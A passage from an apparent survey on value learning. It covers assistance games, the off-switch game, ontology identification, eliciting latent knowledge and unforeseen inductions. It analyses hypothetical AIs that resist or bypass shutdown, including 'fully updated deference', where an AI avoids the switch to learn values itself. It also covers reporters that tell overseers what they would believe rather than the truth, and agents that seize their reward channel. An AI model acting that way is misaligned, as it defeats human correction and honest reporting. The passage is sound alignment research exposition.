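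The robot therefore needs to remember only its belief about $\theta$. Everything else that matters is in the current state, which both players can see, and $\theta$ is the only thing the human knows that the robot doesn't. If two different afternoons of cooking leave the same food on the counter and the same probability that the human wants soup, the robot should take the same next action.

The reduction makes the problem easier than a general game with hidden information, but it can still be very hard because the coordinator has to consider every possible rule for the human. With four actions for each cook, there are 4² × 4 = 64 joint instructions for two recipes and 4¹⁰ × 4, or about 4.2 million, for ten. Malik and colleagues avoided this by calculating the human's best response to each robot plan directly, which leaves only the robot's four actions to search. Their method also allows for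 an imperfect human, as long as the designer can specify how the probability of each human action depends on its value.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small example to prove that efficient behavior can be bad teaching. A human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

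An "expert" human maximizes the value of the two items without thinking about the robot, making two staples whenever $\theta$ is below 0.5 and two paperclips whenever it is above. A robot that expects this and sees two staples can infer only that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5. Since it will learn nothing more, its best policy is to act on the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples.

Suppose that $\theta$ is 0.49, so the human values the two items almost equally:

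| The human makes | Value of the human's items | The robot acts on | The robot makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | θ = 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | θ = 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

By giving up 0.02 in the demonstration, the human gains 4.1 from the robot's work.

The same calculation shows when teaching pays. Making one of each always leads to a total of 1 + 50 = 51, because a paperclip and a staple together are worth 1. Making two staples leads to 92 staples, worth $92(1-\theta)$. The two are equal when

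$$92(1-\theta) = 51, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{41}{92} \approx 0.446.$$

By symmetry, making two paperclips becomes better once $\theta$ exceeds 51/92, or about 0.554. Between 41/92 and 51/92, the human should make one of each. Knowing this doesn't change the robot's best responses. If the human makes one of each, the robot can infer that $\theta$ lies between those values, where the average $\theta$ is still 0.5. If the human makes two staples, the robot can infer that $\theta$ is below 41/92, and making 90 staples is still best.

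The example proves that expert demonstrations aren't always optimal, but the average benefit of teaching here is small. Only about 11% of possible humans have a $\theta$ in the teaching range. Averaged over all possible humans, teaching raises the expected total from 69 to about 69.3.

The advantage was clearer in a navigation experiment. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot then started from a random square and steered itself. Rewards depended on the distance to either three or ten landmarks. In one run, the expert human went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teaching human visited both of the good areas. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested 500 random reward functions in each condition, and teaching beat expert demonstration on all three of their measures:

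- the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true reward function,
- the difference between the routes that the estimated and true functions would produce,
- the distance between the estimated and true parameters.

The simulated teachers knew how the robot learned, which real people may not know. In another test, the robot did best when it assumed the human's behavior was somewhat random. A robot that assumes completely random behavior learns nothing from it, and one that assumes perfect behavior can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share the same best route.

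CIRL doesn't remove the ambiguity that Amin and Singh described. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes CIRL as limited to a single environment, so several reward functions may still fit everything the human does there.

### A human policy as the rule of evidence

A CIRL robot is a value learner in Dewey's sense, with the values of $\theta$ as its candidate utility functions. Dewey's designer had to write $P_2$ by hand, but in CIRL it follows from a model of how the human behaves. If $\pi^H$ gives the probability of each human action for a person who wants $\theta$, then

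$$P(\theta \mid h) \propto P_0(\theta) \prod_t \pi^H(a_t^H \mid s_t, b_t, \theta),$$

where $b_t$ is the robot's belief at step $t$. For the sandwich drone, the designer would no longer write "the reply 'home' is evidence for $U_{\text{home}}$". The drone would work this out from the assumption that people who want a sandwich at home say "home".

This lets the robot use many kinds of behavior as evidence, including pointing, hesitating and reaching for the off switch. It also fixes $\theta$ before the robot acts, which Armstrong agreed would solve the problem of manipulation. The difficulty is now $\pi^H$, because the robot has to know how people with different goals would act, including how they would act because a robot is watching. The mathematics gives the best pair of policies for two players who can agree on a plan beforehand, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody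 can program a person to follow such a plan.

### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

Armstrong had tried to make an agent indifferent to its off switch by adjusting its utility function. The Berkeley group argued that a robot unsure of its goal could have a positive reason to keep the switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action whose value to the human, $U$, only the human knows.

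| The robot's choice | If the human presses the switch | If the human doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | $U$ | $U$ |
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

If the human is rational, they press the switch only when $U$ is negative. Waiting therefore gives the robot the action when it is good and 0 when it is bad. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices is

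$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}.$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that $U$ could have either sign.

Russell later gave a numerical example, which *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses to examine the argument. An assistant named Rob could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

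The robot waits because the human's decision whether to press the switch gives it information about $U$. If it thought the switch would go off at random, waiting could never beat choosing the better of acting and shutting down. The same is true of a robot that is certain of $U$ and thinks the human might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered it reasonable for a robot not to wait in some cases. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

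A small chance of error can undo the result. Neth points out that Rob might mishear Alice. Suppose Rob mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, 10% of the time. In the first version of the example, asking is still worth 0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 8 = 15.4, so Rob asks. In the second version, where Rob is more confident, asking is worth only 0.9 × 40.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 36.4, so he books the hotel without asking. He would do the same at any error rate above about 1.2%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, published in 2017, solves the game for any pattern of human error and any beliefs, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

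Neth also questions whether a robot would always want to learn. The argument that it would resembles Good's theorem about free information, which assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse information because it could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is too demanding for any practical machine, so a realistic robot should allow for the chance that it will update badly. Neth shows that it can sometimes be rational for such a robot to turn down free information.

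Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that ignores what it knows about its customers will wait more often but choose worse actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss grew with the number of actions available.

### When the robot's model is wrong

Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the argument for deference can fail when something has gone wrong with the machine, which is when an off switch is most useful.

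In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error and the robot calculates $2 + 52\theta$. A robot with this error values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it about $\theta$. In 5% of cases the result is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the human can't achieve a positive expected value.

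Adding a shutdown command worth 0 doesn't help, because the faulty robot also calculates that shutting down is worse than continuing. It is uncertain about $\theta$, as it should be under the theory, but no value of $\theta$ would make it stop. A wrong starting distribution over $\theta$ can cause the same problem.

Carey compared this with a robot that has to obey the shutdown command because separate code enforces it. The human can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This yields a value of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an expected value of 0.9. The protection fails if the robot can reach the risky outcome by bypassing the switch. Carey concluded that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small module that programmers can verify, and that the robot should have no incentive to remove it.

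A robot could instead test its model of the human before relying on it. Under one proposal, it would obey orders for a fixed period, check whether the model had predicted them, and defer to the human permanently if it hadn't. Carey described a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. When the human keeps ordering the good action, the robot's predictions look perfect, so it passes the test and then performs the bad action indefinitely.

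### Deference that ends with learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that in their game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the reference site Arbital, develops this into a general objection. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the article was MIRI's reply to Russell's group at Berkeley.

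In the article's example, an AI considers three utility functions and has begun to pursue the first. It sees its programmers walking toward the off switch and concludes that the first function must be wrong, which leaves the other two equally likely. The best compromise between them is worth 0.4 under either one, but the programmers, who know which is right, would achieve 0.7 without the AI. Shutting down is therefore better than pursuing the compromise.

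But the AI could also avoid the switch, study the programmers until it knows which function is correct, and then pursue that function more effectively than they can. If this would achieve 0.95, the AI resists shutdown. The programmers can't easily prevent this by making the AI unable to learn from them. The AI defers only because it thinks their behavior depends on the correct function, and for the same reason it can learn the function by watching them.

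The objection matters most if the AI would end up with the wrong answer. If its starting beliefs were good enough for the evidence to lead it to what people really value, its eventual refusal to defer would do much less harm. According to Arbital, such starting beliefs would largely solve the problem, but nobody knows how to write them. Without them, an AI that can foresee where its learning will lead should behave much like one that already has the wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color and is unsure only about the color. People could correct the color but couldn't persuade the AI to stop making paperclips.

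Carey's sign error and this objection both depend on a mistake that the robot considers impossible. The off-switch theorem gives no protection against such a mistake, because it shows only that a robot will defer about things it is unsure of, provided it trusts the human's judgment and can't learn more easily in some other way.

### Settling the goal in one move

CIRL games, which researchers now usually call assistance games, remain hard to solve. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) looked for a class of games in which a robot can learn the goal from a single action. In their example, a human and a robot build a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. The human wants either a low shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top.

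Suppose that a robot using ordinary IRL starts with a 20% probability for the low shape, and the human puts a block at the side. Someone who wants the low shape would certainly do this, while someone who wants the tall shape and ignores the robot would do it half the time. The probability of the low shape rises to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3},$$

so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human had put the first block on top, the robot would have completed the tall shape too. Whenever the starting probability is below 1/3, a person who wants the low shape has no way to get it, however rationally the robot expects them to act.

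Lazarski and Fernández Fisac had the robot assume that the human anticipates how an IRL robot would respond. A person who wants the tall shape should then put the first block on top, because this removes all doubt. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean the low shape and adds its own block there. They proved that this reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever every goal has its own distinct signal and the human loses nothing by sending it. The proof doesn't cover the paperclip game, because three demonstrations can't distinguish every possible value of $\theta$.

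The method depends on people choosing their actions as signals. With the same 20% starting probability, the chances of building the right shape are:

| Robot | Human who anticipates the robot | Human who ignores the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | 80% | 80% |
| Robot that expects signals | 100% | 60% |

The robot that expects signals does worse with the second human because half of the people who want the tall shape start at the side, and the robot misreads them. Earlier critics had cited this sensitivity to assumptions about the human as a reason to prefer the simpler robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied that a robot that responds more strongly to people's actions gives them more control over the result. In this example, a person who learns the signals can get either shape from the robot that expects them, while someone who wants the low shape can never get it from the IRL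 robot.

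## Keeping a goal when the world model changes

In a CIRL game, the human and the robot see the same states and describe them in the same terms. Learning changes the robot's beliefs about the goal, but not the list of states the goal refers to. A machine that did science would soon need to describe the world in terms that no such list includes. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to model the world, and when that ontology changes, a goal defined in the old one may have no meaning in the new one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis, which the agent must resolve before it can plan.

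### A diamond maker without atoms

Soares illustrated the problem with a machine whose only goal is to produce diamond. Its programmers think of matter as made of atoms, so they rate each training outcome by the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. They also write a tool that finds atoms in the machine's world model. Later the machine adopts a better model, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool searches these objects for carbon atoms and finds none, so the machine rates every outcome in the new model equally.

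The machine keeps acting because it still gives the old model some probability. Suppose it considers the new model 99.9% likely and the old one 0.1% likely. It can run a diamond factory that makes 100 grams, or dismantle the factory to search for "fundamental" carbon atoms. The search would yield 101 grams if the old model is right and nothing otherwise. The factory scores 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 and the search scores 0.101, so the machine dismantles the factory. With a tool that worked in both models, the factory would have scored 100.

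Ontology identification is the task of finding, inside a new or learned world model, the things that a goal was originally about. If the goal is about carbon atoms, a chemist would tell the machine that these are the atoms whose nuclei contain six protons. Soares wanted the machine to work this out for itself, including for models that no programmer has seen. His machine faces this task each time its model changes, while Hibbard's agent faced it only once, when it had to match a written description to the model it had learned.

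Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains that the example deliberately uses diamond because it seems to have a crisp definition, which avoids the difficulty of conveying complex human values. The programmers may still not know what our universe is made of at the most basic level. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, wrote that an accurate quantum model should contain something corresponding to atoms, but the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases.

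### Why reward-based agents escape

AIXI always keeps its goal when its world model changes. Its goal is to maximize reward, which is part of each observation, and the set of possible observations stays the same however much the agent's theories change. For example, a greenhouse controller can add a reward of 1 to its total whether its model represents tomatoes as plants, cells or particles.

But the agent pursues the reward instead of the tomatoes, which is why de Blanc rejected reward-based goals. Soares applied the same objection to a formal measure of intelligence that Hutter and Shane Legg had developed. The measure adds up the rewards an agent would collect in every computable environment, giving more weight to simple environments. An agent with a very high score would be extremely good at taking over its own reward channel, so the score doesn't show how well it would achieve a goal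 in the world.

Soares also doubted that designers could make cheating harder than succeeding. He cited an automated search that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had used to design an oscillating circuit. The search turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers.

Dewey's utility function over histories also keeps its meaning when the world model changes, but the designer has to work out in advance what every history implies about the amount of diamond in the world.

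The alternative is to score what actually happens. In AIXI's framework, a possible world is a computer program together with a record of actions and observations, and nothing in the program is labeled "atom". For this reason, the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* lists ontology identification as an open technical problem. The problem is to work out how to locate a goal's ontology in a given world model, and which kinds of world model make this possible.

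### De Blanc's two maps

De Blanc proposed a systematic way to translate a utility function from an old model to a new one. The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the world enters a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. Two kinds of matrix describe such a model:

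- There is one transition matrix $T^x$ for each action $x$. Column $j$ gives the probability of each next state if the agent takes action $x$ in state $j$. The superscript is a label, not a power.
- There is one output matrix $A$. Column $j$ gives the probability of each observation in state $j$.

The old model has the subscript 0 and the new model the subscript 1. The translation uses a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. It runs in this direction because the utility function accepts only old states, so the agent must convert a new state before it can score it. The map is stochastic, which means that each column of $\phi$ is a probability distribution over old states. If the row $u_0$ lists the utilities of the old states, the utilities of the new states are

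$$u_1 = u_0\,\phi.$$

A new state that corresponds half to an old state worth 1 and half to one worth 0 is therefore worth 0.5.

De Blanc wanted $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. It should match each state with its counterpart if the models were identical apart from those names, and come close to doing so if they were nearly identical. He added a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse. He then required each model to be able to simulate the other, an idea computer scientists call bisimulation.

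One can predict the result of action $x$ in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, applying the old transition matrix and translating the result back. This gives $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$, which should be close to $T_1^x$. The same should hold in the other direction. The models should also predict similar observations, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$, and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ close to $A_0$.

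De Blanc measured closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution $P$ and an approximation $Q$, it is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are equal. If a fair coin has the true distribution (0.5, 0.5) and the approximation is (0.75, 0.25), the divergence is about 0.21 bits, using logarithms to base 2. It is infinite if the approximation gives probability 0 to something that can happen. For two matrices, de Blanc added up the divergences of their columns. The best pair of maps minimizes

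$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\,T_1^x\phi^{-1}) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which gives matrices of incompatible sizes. His text describes the terms as they appear here.)

### A corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so $u_0 = (0, 0, 0, 1)$. In $T_0^R$, the old model's matrix for moving right, each of the first three columns has a 1 in the row of the next cell, and the fourth column has a 1 in the fourth row. In $A_0$, the columns for the two inner cells are identical,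 because those cells look the same to the agent.

The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thought it should still go to the right end, though one could just about argue for the cell before it, because the corridor is longer than the agent expected. He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, a method that starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The table shows the best $\phi$ he found. Each column gives the probabilities of the old cells for one new cell:

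| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new ends correspond to the old ends, and the new middle cell is split almost equally between the two old inner cells. Multiplying by $u_0$ picks out the bottom row, so the new utilities are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Only the right end has any value, so the agent goes there, as de Blanc thought it should.

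The maps are less accurate in the middle of the corridor. In the new model, moving right from the middle cell always leads to the fourth cell. When the old model simulates this move, $\phi$ first places the agent in the old second or third cell, and the move takes it to the old third or fourth. The second map then sends the old third cell to the new fourth cell with probability 0.715, and the old fourth cell to the new fifth. The simulation therefore assigns the correct cell a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715 ≈ 0.36, and the fifth cell 0.50. Translating the middle cell to the old model and back returns the middle cell only 28% of the time, so de Blanc's observation that such a round trip nearly recovers the original information holds at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle.

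This experiment shows that the criterion gives a sensible answer in one case. The search found several local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve, and de Blanc reported the best of ten runs. He didn't say how the other solutions would have translated the goal, and ten runs can't rule out a better solution.

The goal was also unusually easy to translate, because the agent can see when it is at the right end. A utility function that gave 1 for this observation would have still worked after the change without any map. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, the same $\phi$ would give the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell 0.496, and it is hard to say whether those values are correct.

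De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large models. He hoped that others would extend it to continuous models and to agents whose sensors change. He also suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

### Models with several levels

Soares suspected the solution would require a different kind of world model. People rarely think of everyday objects as collections of atoms, and they describe their goals at a higher level. A machine whose model had several levels could keep "diamond" at one level while its physics changed at a lower one. Soares also suggested reusing the original training examples after each change. The machine would infer from its new model what the programmers had been labelling, and attach the labels to that. He thought both ideas needed new insights before anyone could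 formalize them.

A machine that learns its goal from people has a further problem, because its world model includes those people. Soares pointed out that the machine may at first represent its operator as a simple reward function, and later as a changing body of cells made of atoms. It has to recognize the operator in each version of the model and then find the operator's preferences.

Christiano doubted that ontology identification was worth treating as a separate problem. He expected any good method for inferring people's goals from their behavior to also handle ontology identification, but he didn't see how solving it would help infer those goals. He also thought that models with several levels would capture only part of what people know. Facts about someone's dog are, in a sense, facts about the underlying physics, but nobody represents them that way. He would have been very surprised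 if all complex beliefs were simplified descriptions of a lower level.

Supporters of separate work replied that a partial solution would still be useful for machines with concrete physical goals, such as making diamonds. A machine that learns from people also needs to account for how their ontology differs from its own. If it assumes that people plan using the machine's model of physics, it will mistake their ignorance for a preference. Suppose someone who knows nothing about radiation keeps a glowing antique clock by the bed. A machine that knows the paint is radioactive may conclude that the owner doesn't mind the exposure.

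The machine could avoid translation by planning with people's model of the world. It could still find plans they would never have thought of, but it would give up the better predictions of its own model. In the example, it would leave the clock where it was.

### Asking a model about the diamond

Christiano later took up the problem. He had been considering ways to extract what a trained network knows, and ontology identification was the most obvious obstacle. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted footage would seem to show the diamond still in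 place. But the predictor must represent the trick somehow, or it could not have predicted the footage.

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply training answers only for cases they understand, and two very different reporters would get all of these right:

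- The direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's model corresponds to the diamond, and reports on that.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage, and reports that conclusion.

*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the second reporter, the human simulator, as a map that translates the observations correctly but fills in everything else as a human would. It agrees with the direct translator until a plan fools people into thinking the diamond is safe when it is gone. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

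De Blanc's criterion has the same weakness, as Christiano and colleagues point out. Suppose the old model has two states, "diamond present" and "diamond gone", and the camera shows a diamond in the first and an empty pedestal in the second. The new model adds a state in which the diamond is gone and a picture of one covers the lens. If $\phi$ translates this state as "gone", then $A_0\phi$ predicts an empty pedestal with certainty, but the camera shows a diamond, so the divergence is infinite. Translating the state as "present" matches the observation exactly, so the criterion selects this false translation and the agent counts the picture as the diamond.

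Penalizing complicated reporters can favor the direct translator, which only needs to know how the predictor represents a few objects, over a human simulator, which needs a whole model of how people think. Christiano and colleagues found that the penalty can also favor the simulator. They imagined an AI that models its world as a huge grid of cells, each on or off, while people think in terms of objects that are large patterns of cells. A translator has to store the patterns. If people's rules about objects take 10,000 bits to write down and each cell in a pattern takes one bit, the translator is simpler than the simulator for a pattern of 1,000 cells but not for one of a million.

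Comparing answers across many cases could reveal a human simulator. Suppose some feature of a plan gives a 49% chance of camera tampering and a 1% chance that the vault really stops the thief. People don't know what the feature does, and they consider each event 1% likely. The diamond will look safe about half the time. Since people find the two explanations equally plausible, a human simulator reports tampering in 25% of cases and a safe diamond in 25%. It reports both together in only 0.5% of cases, although unrelated events this common would coincide in about 6%. The direct translator's answers don't have this pattern, so trainers could penalize the pattern. But a more elaborate simulator could find such patterns and adjust its answers to hide them.

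These counterexamples show that a training method could fail, not that it probably would. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that would work with any predictor. They thought a clean change in physics, like the one in Soares's example, was useful for thinking about the problem but not very likely. They worried more about networks whose internal concepts don't correspond to human ones at any level. If they had to protect a real system at short notice, they would train many different reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any reported tampering.

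### A dispute over automatic identification

Some researchers who responded to the ARC report argued that a reliable automatic method would be suspiciously powerful. They considered a method that takes cases people can judge and produces a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", but does answer "yes" in at least one case outside the training set. Because this new answer must be correct, one can add it to the training set and run the method again. If a suitable predictor exists at every stage, the process can stop only when the method answers every case correctly.

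Their objection was that people's values affect how they extend a concept to strange cases. Suppose a surgical machine replaces a dog with its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs all work, but it can no longer digest any food on Earth and will starve. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. To extend "healthy" and "diamond" correctly, a method would need information that the reversal matters for the dog but not for the diamond, even though its training examples contained only factual questions. The researchers asked where this information could have come from, but they had no formal proof that such a method is impossible.

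Critics replied that the argument starts with questions that have objective answers and then applies its conclusion to questions that don't. They said a reporter could answer "ambiguous" about the mirror-image dog, and a planner could choose only plans that get a clear "yes". The researchers answered that recognizing an ambiguous case already requires knowing what people value, since moving or rotating the dog is harmless but reflecting it is not.

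The critics also pointed out that the argument assumes a suitable predictor exists for every larger set of cases, including the philosophically difficult ones. Its strange conclusion may only show that this assumption is false. A vault guard could work well without covering the difficult cases, because its owner would be content with plans that clearly leave the diamond in place. An AI expected to reshape the world would encounter such cases much more often.

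### Extending a concept to new cases

Christiano and colleagues set such unfamiliar cases aside and described Armstrong's work as the other half of ontology identification. Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for when the concepts behind a goal break down. He uses "concept extrapolation" for when an agent extends those concepts to the new situation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he described a continuum from the discovery of new physics to the question of whether a repainted car is still a car.

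Armstrong's formal version describes a world model as a set of features with a probability distribution over their values. For a gas, the features might be pressure, volume and temperature, related by the ideal gas law. A newer model might describe moving atoms instead. To compare the models, one translates between their features and compares the distributions. If the atoms reproduce the gas law exactly, the new model only adds detail. If they produce small deviations, the old model contained errors, and it may be less clear what its concepts should refer to.

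Some concepts have more than one successor. The everyday idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to an account of how people sense heat. A heater meant to keep a room warm must use one or the other, and the choice matters when a draft makes 21 degrees feel cold.

Armstrong's group began testing these ideas on images. In one example, an AI learns its reward from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". It then becomes able to change the words, so the faces and words no longer go together. The group published a benchmark in which an AI has to notice the mismatch and produce several possible interpretations of its reward.

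The number of candidates depends on the world as well as on the training examples. Armstrong described images that show either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but a program could use hundreds, such as the left edge of the upper zero. If the program later receives unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it learns that the upper and lower digits can vary separately. If the halves of a digit could vary separately, different features would matter.

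Armstrong regarded concept extrapolation as central to making AI safe, but he said that no theory guarantees its success or failure. He described his formalism as so general that one can easily construct examples of both. He thought experiments would settle more than theory would.

### Concepts that another model must contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when one agent can be certain that another agent's model contains its concepts. They considered two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with hidden variables, called latents, and the two agents may use completely different ones. Alice wants a latent that can be calculated from Bob's, whichever latents Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent meets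 two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
- **Redundancy:** the latent can be worked out from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

They call such a variable a natural latent. In a container of gas that has settled to an even temperature, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the exact states of the molecules in two well-separated regions. Either region is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely. Given the temperature, the molecules in one region provide almost no further information about those in the other. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent, and Bob's model must contain it in some form, even if he has no word for it.

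Bob's latent also has to explain the whole connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so everything the two parts have in common must be recoverable from it. That includes Alice's latent, because it can be calculated from each part alone. Conversely, Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent. If Alice's latent can be calculated from every latent Bob could use, it can therefore be calculated from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

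The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. After seeing the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first majority is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a completely unknown yes-or-no answer. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

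De Blanc had to search for a map between two models without knowing whether a good one existed. If a designer could define diamond through natural latents, a good map would exist for every new model that met the theorem's conditions. Suitable natural latents don't always exist, so the designer would first have to establish that they do, and would then still have to find the map.

The theorem also requires the two models to make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, so its guarantee covers only concepts that depend on predictions the new model keeps. But an agent often changes its ontology because its old predictions were wrong, like the one that expected to cross the corridor in three steps and needed four.

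Concepts may often carry over even without a guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already divide the world into much the same things as adults do. Researchers have found apparent representations of human concepts inside neural networks, and Huh and colleagues suggested in 2024 that different networks converge on similar internal representations. People have also merged separate networks into one, but this is the weakest evidence because those networks usually began as copies of the same original. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that convergence is the default, at least to a large extent. Christiano and colleagues were less sure in 2021. They thought language models might do some of their thinking in alien ways and become harder to understand as they improve.

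A shared concept would not by itself solve the vault problem. A network that represents whether the diamond is there may also represent whether a person would think so, and the two match in every case people can check. Christiano and colleagues suggested that someone who found a single neuron for each might tell which is which from their connections to other neurons. They expected the hard cases to be those where the familiar concept is a very complicated function of the whole network.

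## Noticing when examples leave the goal open

An agent can learn the wrong concept even when its world model contains the one its programmers had in mind, because the training examples may fit both. Soares called such mistakes "unforeseen inductions". They arise from inductive ambiguity, where several goals fit the examples equally well but differ on new cases.

Soares imagined programmers who want a machine to value human happiness. They train it on real examples, giving high ratings to happy people and low ratings to people suffering pointlessly. But every example also fits the simpler goal of having human-shaped things that proclaim happiness, which could lead the machine to build the mechanical dolls mentioned earlier. A single example of a doll with a low rating would rule out the simpler goal. Soares thought programmers could easily leave that example out because the point seems too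 obvious to need one.

In ordinary life the two goals almost never conflict, since nearly everything that has looked human and happy has been a person. But a machine acting on its goal can create exceptions. Soares quotes Russell's remark that a system optimizing only some of the variables will often set the others to extreme values. A machine that counts only happy-looking figures has every reason to make them small and mindless, using few resources for each, because it can then make more of them.

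### Did the tank classifier exist?

Soares introduced the problem with an old parable. Researchers train a program to find tanks hidden in woods. It correctly sorts the training photographs and others that the researchers held back, but it fails on new ones. The program has learned to measure brightness, because the photographers took the pictures with tanks on a cloudy day and the pictures of empty woods on a sunny day.

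The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay that collects many versions of it, traces none of them to a primary source. The versions differ on the decade, the army, the kind of photograph and the unintended cue the network used. Among writers on value learning, Soares puts the tanks under clouds, while Arbital puts them in sunshine. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, retells a version in which the network has to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones.

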